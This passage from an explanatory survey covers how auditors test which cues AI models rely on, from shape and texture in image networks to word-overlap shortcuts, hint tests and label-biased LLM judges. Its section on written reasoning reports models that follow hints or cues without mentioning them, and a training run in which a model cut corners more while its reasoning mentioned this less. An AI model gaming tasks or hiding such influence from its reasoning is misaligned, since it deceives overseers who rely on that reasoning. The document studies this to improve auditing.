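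An ordinary ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. Texture makes up about half of their sum, compared with 78% on the style-transfer images. As expected, the BagNet limited to 9-by-9 pixel patches has a sensitivity of only 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture.

The difference between the two scores is clearest for *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. One strong version raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the style-transfer images from 22% to 74%. On REFINED-BIAS, the same network's sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 for shape and from 0.57 to 0.50 for texture. Anyone who looked only at the shape-bias ratio would wrongly conclude that the network had become much better at using shape.

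Storing a network's numbers less precisely to save memory has a similar effect. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the usual measure of shape bias rose as precision fell, while accuracy and both sensitivities got worse.

REFINED-BIAS was validated on 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training. Four kinds of training were expected to favour shape, and adversarial training was expected to favour neither cue. The benchmark's results matched all five expectations, whereas the style-transfer images showed no clear effect for two of the four and a strong one for adversarial training. The expectations could be wrong, which weakens the support this agreement gives the benchmark. The results also depend on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, networks trained specifically to use shape no longer showed a clear shift towards it.

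The benchmark also doesn't put the cues in conflict. Kim and colleagues calculate a "preference" from the two sensitivities, and argue that this avoids mistaking a failure to recognise one cue for a preference for the other. But a network might handle both cues equally well and still follow texture every time they disagree, so the benchmark complements a conflict test but can't replace it. A black-box tester who receives only one label can't calculate these scores, but can use the accuracy on each cue alone as a rougher substitute.

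### What an auditor can claim

Results for the basic ResNet-50 show how much each measure supports.

| Measure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 22% shape bias on style-transfer images | When the cues conflict in images like these, texture wins more often than shape |
| Reliance | 80% of accuracy left after smoothing | This amount of smoothing costs the network about a fifth of its accuracy on these photographs |
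| Sensitivity | 0.56 for contours, 0.57 for patches | The network can often use either cue alone, in these categories |

None of these results supports the general claim that "ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture". Testers should also state in their claims which images they used and how they changed them, since both can alter the result.

Each measure helps to predict a different failure. The pneumonia detector, for example, used a metal token on the X-ray to recognise the hospital. An auditor could put a token from a hospital with many pneumonia cases onto healthy scans. If the detector starts reporting pneumonia, it will probably make the same mistake whenever a real token is misleading. To measure reliance, the auditor could cover the token and record the fall in accuracy, which predicts what happens at a hospital that uses no tokens.

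Suppose covering the token lowers accuracy only from 90% to 85%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The detector is then fairly sensitive to the information in the rest of the scan and could work without the token. But it might still follow a misleading token on most healthy scans, so the small drop wouldn't justify calling it safe. If accuracy fell to 50% instead, the detector couldn't detect pneumonia without the token, and the developers would have to retrain it.

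## Setting wording against meaning in language models

Testers can rarely change one cue in a text without changing others. In images, an auditor can cover the metal token on an X-ray without touching the lungs, and van Dijk and de Croon could shrink a car without moving it. But suppose a tester wants to know whether a model rates restaurant reviews by the word "good" or by the sentence's meaning. "The food was not good" reverses the meaning of "The food was good", but it is also longer and contains a negation, which may itself be a cue. "The food was bad" keeps the original length but loses the word being tested. "The food was hardly good" keeps the word but changes the tone.

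A cue in text can be a word, a grammatical pattern, or the length or style of a sentence, and every sentence has all of these at once. Image cues can be hard to separate too, as the style-transfer pictures showed, but a program can at least vary position or size without changing the other cues. With text, researchers mostly have to look for sentences whose wording happens to suggest one answer and whose meaning suggests another.

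### Word overlap against entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the best-known test of this kind, HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It uses *natural language inference*, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but it would then wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

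McCoy and colleagues suspected that models use three such rules, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap.** A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- **Subsequence.** A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

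The usual training data encourage these rules. Of the 392,702 training examples in MNLI, 2,158 support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and keep the overlap rule.

HANS has 30 sentence templates, five that support each rule and five that contradict it, with 1,000 examples per template. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis as absurd, the way it could reject "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in every grammatical role the test needed.

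McCoy et al. tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, on the HANS dataset. The models were nearly always right where word-overlap rules give the right answer. Where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy on entailed pairs (75%) as on the others (77%). This suggests that people also find the sentences hard, but that their mistakes don't follow word overlap.

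BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, because the same version did well on tests of subject–verb agreement. Most of the models did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. But the repair was partly superficial, because BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right when the added data included passive premises only where there was no entailment. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

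Every hypothesis in HANS overlaps fully with its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, artificial sentence would get the same scores as one that relies on word overlap. Distinguishing between the two would also require hypotheses with little overlap. The table shows four possible hypotheses for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor".

| Hypothesis | Entailed? | A model that follows overlap | A model that always answers "entailment" |
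|---|---|---|---|
| The actor advised the lawyer | Yes | Entailment | Entailment |
| The lawyer advised the actor | No | Entailment | Entailment |
| A performer gave advice to an attorney | Yes | No entailment | Entailment |
| An attorney gave advice to a performer | No | No entailment | Entailment |

HANS contains only the kinds of pair in the first two rows of the table. The models' good scores on MNLI show that they don't give the same answer for every pair of ordinary sentences, but they could still do so for sentences built from templates.

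### Teaching an ambiguous task

With HANS, the tester has to guess which cues predicted the right answers in the training data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, instead made the training data deliberately ambiguous. They trained models to sort sentences into two classes that differed in two ways at once. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither feature. The test sentences had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

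Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The researchers generated sentences in sets of eight that crossed the linguistic feature, the surface feature and the type of template, so that a model couldn't pass by recognising a template from training. They scored each model from 1 (always follows the linguistic feature) to −1 (always follows the surface feature).

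They also trained each model on each feature alone, and discarded a conflict result if the model had failed to learn either of the two features involved. This separates preference from sensitivity, since a model that can't identify the main verb can only use "the".

The models were 13 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Twelve were pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the public version on about 30 billion. Most could learn the linguistic features, but only the public version regularly preferred them, which suggests that models need far more text to favour grammatical features than to recognise them. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few ambiguous training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, while those pretrained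 on 10 million or 100 million needed between 0.3% and 1%. Capitalising words as in a title influenced the models strongly, while sentence length had little effect.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, moved this design into the prompt, so testers can use it on models they can't retrain. A prompt might contain eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 test examples on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Neither reading of the label is a mistake, since a user could have meant either.

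The experiments used two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002, the second of which had extra training to follow instructions. Both relied much more on sentiment than on features such as topic and length. On pairs of sentences, davinci tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 followed whether one sentence entailed the other. Averaged over the tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature on 31% of test examples. An instruction to use that feature raised this to 55%, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64%. The same instruction slightly lowered davinci's figure.

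### What later models do

BERT-style models still fail HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT gets about 10%, 1% and 5% of the conflict items right for the three rules. Larger language models vary widely. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on HANS questions without giving examples. Each cell below gives accuracy (%) where the rule gives the right answer, then accuracy where it fails.

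| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much like BERT. Mistral-7B made the opposite error and missed about half of the real entailments, so its high scores on conflict items partly reflect a general tendency not to answer "entailment". Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on conflict items for the constituent rule to 94.0% but lowered its score on those for the subsequence rule to 61.3%.

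Examples in the prompt can raise or lower accuracy. With three examples from MNLI, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on constituent conflicts fell from 40.2% to 9.3%. But in *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and far better with them. They took the examples from each benchmark's own data, which may explain the difference. MNLI examples mostly agree with the overlap rule, whereas HANS examples can show the model that the rule fails.

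A few newer models do very well on a related conflict, in which a logical argument can be valid even though its conclusion is hard to believe. Six of the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%, so believability can't have decided many of its answers.

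A model that does well on intact text may still be able to use a shortcut. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used cue suppression on eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting all the nouns from MNLI items. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy. They might have memorised the items or used surviving cues such as "not", which often marks a contradiction in MNLI.

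To separate these explanations, the researchers built 368 new items, most of them from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some items followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75% against 37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the items that avoided the cues. With the text intact, every model scored at least 93% on both types of item. These models can draw the inference without the cue, but they can also exploit the cue when little else is left in the text.

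### Sentence patterns and subject areas

The grammatical pattern of a sentence may be a cue to its subject. If a certain kind of question is nearly always about geography in the training data, a model might learn to give geographical answers to anything with that pattern. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle, and the answer is "France". They compare five conditions:

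- **Exact:** "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonym:** "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" has the same pattern and meaning in different words.
- **Antonym:** "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps the pattern but is meant to break the meaning.
- **Disfluent:** "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" keeps the pattern but is nonsense.
- **Paraphrase:** "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the pattern.

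To control what the models had learned, the researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For countries, the model saw "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" and had to add "France". The researchers then tested each pair in its own pattern and in one from a different subject area, such as Paris in the pattern for artistic genres. The table gives the share of expected answers for the pair's own pattern, then for the other.

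| Condition | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

In the exact and synonym conditions, accuracy fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 when the pattern came from another area, and using a larger model didn't reduce the drop.

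Memorised facts could explain a single odd answer, but not the drops in score, because only the wording around the pair of names changes. A model that links Paris firmly to France might produce "France" after almost any sentence about Paris, including "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", regardless of the pattern. Such a model would score well in every condition and in both kinds of pattern.

The drops show that this wording influences the answer, but not that a pattern overrode a clear meaning. The researchers had made the statements vague on purpose, so the wording was often the main sign of which fact to supply. In one listed error, the statement about Catalonia used wording that training had taught the model to complete by saying what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", but the expected answer was "Spain".

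The antonym and disfluent conditions also lack a real conflict. "Where is Paris undefined?" has no right answer that could compete with "France", and a helpful person might also guess that the writer meant "located". These conditions are closer to cue suppression, since they damage the meaning. Some antonym sentences don't even damage it. In the one for countries, Paris is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" France, and two things that lack detachment are connected.

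The disfluent sentences preserve the pattern exactly but scored 0.24 at most, so the pattern alone did not decide the answer. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 0.84 on paraphrases in the pair's own area, although these break the pattern. The models seem to have relied on familiar words at least as much as on grammar.

A real conflict would use the geography pattern to ask about food in Paris, so that the pattern suggests "France" while the meaning suggests "croissant". The paper uses this case as an illustration, but its main scores measure something else.

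Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. They couldn't know which patterns each model had seen with which subject, so they counted an instruction as belonging to an item's subject if the model answered the item correctly with it, and as foreign otherwise. They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. When the task was to judge the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with instructions counted as belonging to the subject and 0.48 with foreign ones. The corresponding figures were 1.00 and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o.

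This sorting could produce such a gap without any link between patterns and subjects, because a model that fails on an instruction will probably fail on a near-copy too. Llama-4-Maverick had almost no gap on inference questions (0.84 and 0.81). Shaib and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but a model that understood both sets of instructions would also score about the same on each. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models.

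### When one cue brings others with it

To test whether a model treats people differently by race or gender, auditors signal the group with a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, checked whether these signals lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. None of the right answers depended on the user's race or gender.

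In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one signal of race and White users with another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority verdict about the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases. Changing the type of signal also affected answers more than changing the group did. Responses to Black and White users with the same type of signal had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.66 for the same group with different types.

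One reason is that the signals also change other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and raises its reading level, while African American Vernacular English lowers the reading level. The type of signal accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

The models also detect some signals better than others. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users as Black when the prompt explicitly described them that way, but only 9.7% when they wrote in the dialect and fewer than 2% when the signal was an earlier conversation. OLMo2-7B never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It may have been reacting to the unusual wording rather than to race. The experiment can't distinguish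 between these explanations because it compared the dialect only with standard English, without a second dialect as a control.

### Building a conflict from text

Suppose a company uses a model to rank customer complaints by urgency, and an auditor suspects that it responds to angry wording rather than to the problem described. The obvious test is to have the model rank a calm report of a gas leak against a furious complaint about a late parcel.

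1. **Include matched controls.** The auditor needs all four combinations of calm or angry wording with a serious or trivial problem. Otherwise a model that ranks every parcel complaint highly would look like one that follows anger. Angry letters may also be longer, so some calm letters should be padded to the same length with harmless detail.
2. **Write each cue in several ways.** Capital letters, insults and curt sentences can all express anger. The auditor should report the result for each one separately. If only capital letters change the ranking, the model is responding to capital letters, and a claim about anger would be too broad.
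3. **Test each cue alone.** In flat, neutral wording, the model should rank the gas leak above the parcel. An angry letter that mentions no problem shows what the wording does without any competing content.
4. **Check that the model detects the cue.** In a separate conversation, the auditor can ask whether the writer sounds angry. If the model doesn't notice the anger and its rankings don't change, the test has shown little about how it treats angry customers. If the rankings change anyway, some other property of the wording may be responsible.
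5. **Have people check the meaning.** Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the calm and angry versions describe the same problem. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker review all 546 translated components of their dialect prompts, and two needed correction. The check matters most when another language model writes the variants, since a gas leak that becomes "a bit of a smell" in the calm version really is less urgent.

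## Suggestions, labels and remembered facts set against evidence

The angry tone and the gas leak are both in the customer's letter, but a model can also get an answer from outside the material it is supposed to assess. The user may suggest one, a label may make one text look better than another, or the model may remember what is usually true. Testers can make any of these disagree with the evidence. These conflicts are easier to build than the ones in the previous section, because a tester can add a hint without rewording the question, but the results are harder to interpret because a hint is sometimes good evidence.

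### Hints and changed answers

In the usual hint test, the tester asks a model the same question twice, once on its own and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as "I think it's C". If the answer changes to C, the tester checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Miles Turpin and colleagues. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Both groups found cases where models followed a hint and gave plausible reasoning that left it out.

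The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if answers shift towards the hinted option over many questions, the hint caused the shift, whatever reasoning the model writes. That reasoning is also an output, so the hint can affect it too. A model might write an argument for C because of the hint, then answer C because of the argument. The argument would then be a real cause of the answer, even though it doesn't mention the hint.

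A single changed answer is weaker evidence, because many models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model avoids option C on 100 questions. With the hint, 40 answers switch to C. When the tester repeats the questions without the hint, 10 do. The hint therefore caused about 30 of the 40 switches, though nobody can tell which 30. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning for 12 of the 40, it does so in 30% of all switches. But it had no reason to mention the hint in the roughly 10 cases where it would have switched anyway, so the rate among switches the hint caused is probably closer to 12 in 30, or 40%.

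A model working as an agent can also pick up hints from its tools, for example when it searches a user's email. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They wrote 100 scenarios with no factual answer, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was the user's leaning, for instance liberal or conservative, given either as a short summary or as raw material like emails and browsing history. They put the cue, with identical wording, in either the user's message or a tool's output.

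Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the answers and the reasoning separately. It recorded whether each answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference, since a model can mention it without saying that it will act on it. The main measure combines the two:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

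If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the intention, silent following is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer it from raw material. Silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues than for cues in the user's message. How often a model follows cues and how often it states the intention can change independently. OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest drop in stated intentions for tool cues, 77 points, but it rarely followed those cues, so it had little silent following.

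On average, 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, but these rates don't show how many answers the cue changed. Each scenario appears once with each side as the user's preference, so a model that ignored the preference but always picked a side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. A more direct measure would compare how often the model takes the liberal side for liberal users and for conservative ones. The comparison between tool and user is safer because only the cue's place in the conversation changes.

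Tailoring an answer isn't necessarily a mistake either. One of the study's five preferences was whether the user was an expert or a novice, which most people would want a model to take into account.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

If models reliably mentioned the cues that affected them, an auditor could read the reasoning and skip the experiment. But training can make those mentions less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. "Shortcut" there means cutting corners on a task to get a good grade, rather than relying on an unintended cue.

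*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of corner-cutting in its solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with corner-cutting became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

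In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4, but they show that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, though it may help less than one would expect. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score how much each answer seemed tailored to the user, with and without access to the reasoning. They measured how often a tailored answer scored higher than an untailored one, where guessing gives 0.5. With the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.71 to 0.73. Seeing the reasoning raised the figure by 0.01 to 0.02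 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable effect for tool cues.

Asking models to disclose where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer had mixed results. It narrowed the difference between tool and user cues in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models more often followed the user's cues without saying so.

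### Keeping only the correct answers

Some researchers examine a model's written reasoning only on questions it answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can distort the result. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the models reached the new correct answer. A program calculated the correct answer to both versions.

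Let *C* be 1 if the model solved the original problem and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if it solved the changed one. Averaging *A* over only the solved problems gives E[*AC*]/P(*C* = 1). Subtracting the average over all problems, E[*A*], leaves

gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The filter is therefore harmless only if success on the original problem is uncorrelated with success on the changed one. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the originals. It solved 50.7% of the changed problems overall and 58.1% of those whose original it had solved, a gap of 7.4 points. Its success rate on the changed problems that the filter discards works out to about 43%. The gap was positive for all four models that made errors on the originals, though only two of the gaps were statistically significant on their own. The gaps arise partly because the filter keeps more of the easy problems. Pan and Pan also counted missing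 answers as failures, which made the gaps larger.

In a hint test, keeping only the correct answers could hide the whole effect. If every hint is wrong, every answer that follows a hint is wrong too, so this filter removes every case in which the model followed the hint. Pan and Pan point out that Chen and colleagues used a different filter, keeping the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one. Those cases can show how often a model mentions a hint it has followed, but not how often it follows hints.

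### Labels on the work to be judged

Researchers often use language models as judges, for example to pick the better of two answers. A label saying who wrote an answer should rarely matter to a judge that can read the answer. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether labels influenced the judgments of six older models. The models compared 100 pairs of explanations written for the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added invented labels after the two texts, such as a statement that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. They then swapped the labels and left the texts in place, so that a preference for the first text would cancel out.

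The researchers measured the difference between the two labellings in how often the judge chose the first text. This understates how many verdicts changed. If 30 verdicts out of 100 follow the newer label and 10 follow the older one, 40 verdicts have changed but the difference is only 20 points. The researchers also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. The table shows some of the results.

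| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift towards the first label (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or language model | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
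| Qwen3-235B | Black or White author | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

In the last row, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half its explanations, but the label had almost no effect on its verdicts, so mentioning a label doesn't show that it influenced the verdict. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge, and none of the judges mentioned them.

Some of the labels could be evidence. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim may reasonably trust an expert. This reason is much weaker for stories, where the shifts were larger on average (23 points against 18). The study doesn't show whether the labels made judges choose clearly worse texts or only affected choices between texts of similar quality. Testing pairs with a known difference in quality would answer this.

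### A label that is usually right

In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judges would follow a written emotion label that contradicted the sound of a recording. They used 240 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in one of eight emotional tones. Each judge heard the recording and received a written description that included an emotion label attributed to a specialised classifier. In the conflict condition, this label was always wrong. The table compares how often each judge followed the wrong label with how often it named the right emotion from the recording alone, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

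| Judge | Right from the recording alone | Followed the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 91% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 52% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 86% |

The real classifier was right on 80% of these recordings, more than any of the judges managed from the audio alone. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash picks one emotion and the classifier outputs another. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong emotions, the classifier has about a 70% chance of being right and Gemini about 15%. Even for Audio-Flamingo-3, the figures are 57% and 30%. A judge given the classifier's record should therefore defer to it, just as people in Ernst and Banks's experiment gave more weight to the more precise sense. In the test's conflict condition every label is wrong, so this sensible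 policy always fails.

Park and colleagues repeated the test with wrong labels for the recording's language, which most of the judges could recognise almost perfectly. Those judges ignored the labels, and the researchers conclude that judges copy a label only when they can't identify the answer from the audio. But the description also included a transcript, which reveals the language. Gemini 3 Flash named the right language every time even without the recording.

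A second experiment avoids this problem by giving the judge the recording and a reference label with no description. Gemini 3 Flash never followed a wrong language label, but followed 58% to 85% of wrong emotion labels, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. This supports the researchers' explanation. Audio-Flamingo-3 is an exception, because it identified 99% of the languages from the recording alone, yet followed 89% of wrong language labels when they appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. It followed only 7% when the same label came before the question. The model hardly needed the label for this task, and the label's position has little to do with whether it is correct, so its reliance on the hint is a much better candidate for a shortcut than the emotion results.

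The order in which a judge hears two recordings is not evidence of which is better. When Park and colleagues joined two recordings into one audio stream, reversing the order of the recordings never changed which position Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose.

### Remembered facts against a picture

Models can also answer from facts they learned in training. A model that recognises a dog can say it has four legs without counting them, and it will be right for nearly every photograph of a dog. To find out whether a model counts, testers alter the picture.

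Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures to give mammals a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They also altered flags, chess positions and game boards. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average counting accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted from the familiar version or pattern. For animals, accuracy was 2.12%.

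The 17.05% average covers seven kinds of task, two of which don't set memory against counting. One consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. The models got 50.87% of these right, and guessing would get 50%. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. The other uses a newly invented grid in which one cell breaks the pattern, so the misleading information comes from the rest of the picture and not from memory.

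Perfect scores on the unaltered pictures show that the models have learned the usual number, but not that they can count, since they could answer from memory. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of predicted wrong answers to 35.12%, so some errors came from the setting rather than from an inability to count. The remaining errors are harder to explain. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the same benchmark, which suggests that some pictures were difficult.

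*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this difficulty by using mostly small numbers and having people check every picture. It has 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and one with a part missing or added, such as a rabbit with four ears. People who saw the pictures for a few seconds got 98.9% of the normal ones and 97.5% of the altered ones right, by majority vote. With reasoning switched off, the 16 models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Of the models highlighted in the paper, Gemma 4 31B did best on altered pictures, with 64.6%.

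The wrong answers suggest that the models relied on memory rather than simply miscounting. Each question had four options, and 77% of the errors were the usual number. Miscounting alone would have spread the errors over the three wrong options, with perhaps a third on the usual number. Models also gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22–36%).

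People had almost no trouble with these pictures, so the pictures were clear enough that the models should not have needed to answer from memory. Memory would be a reasonable guide if the pictures were unclear, because dogs with five legs are so rare that an apparent fifth leg in a blurred photograph is probably a shadow or another dog. The models may have taken the question to be about dogs in general, but that explains little of the failure. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

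Reasoning didn't help much either. It raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, though the researchers tried it on only four open models. The result may be different for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Documents that disagree

A similar conflict arises when a model answers questions using documents. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) distinguishes conflicts between a document and the model's memory from conflicts between two documents. To build the first kind, a tester asks the question with no documents, notes the model's answer, and then supplies a document that gives a different one. Without asking the question first, the tester can't tell whether the model had a remembered answer for the document to contradict.

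Which source a model should rely on depends on the request. If a document states that Ireland became independent in 1985, a model asked for the date of independence should rely on its memory, or at least question the document. If the user asks what the document says, 1985 is correct. Similarly, a model asked about a contract with unusual terms fails if it answers from its memory of typical contracts, even if its answer would be right for most of them.

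Assefa and Cho studied the second kind of conflict by giving a model two documents with incompatible answers. They swapped the order of the documents to separate a preference for one document from a preference for a position. They also asked the questions without documents to identify those the model could answer from memory. Their main model was a version of Qwen with only 0.8 billion parameters. Even when prompted to describe any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. In 22.4% of cases, it both described the disagreement and left the question open. Such a small model may simply be bad at following instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about large models.

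The design is still useful for larger models because it tests which document a model chooses separately from whether the model reports that the documents disagree. A model could choose the better document every time and still mislead the user by presenting a disputed answer as settled.

### When following the other source is a shortcut

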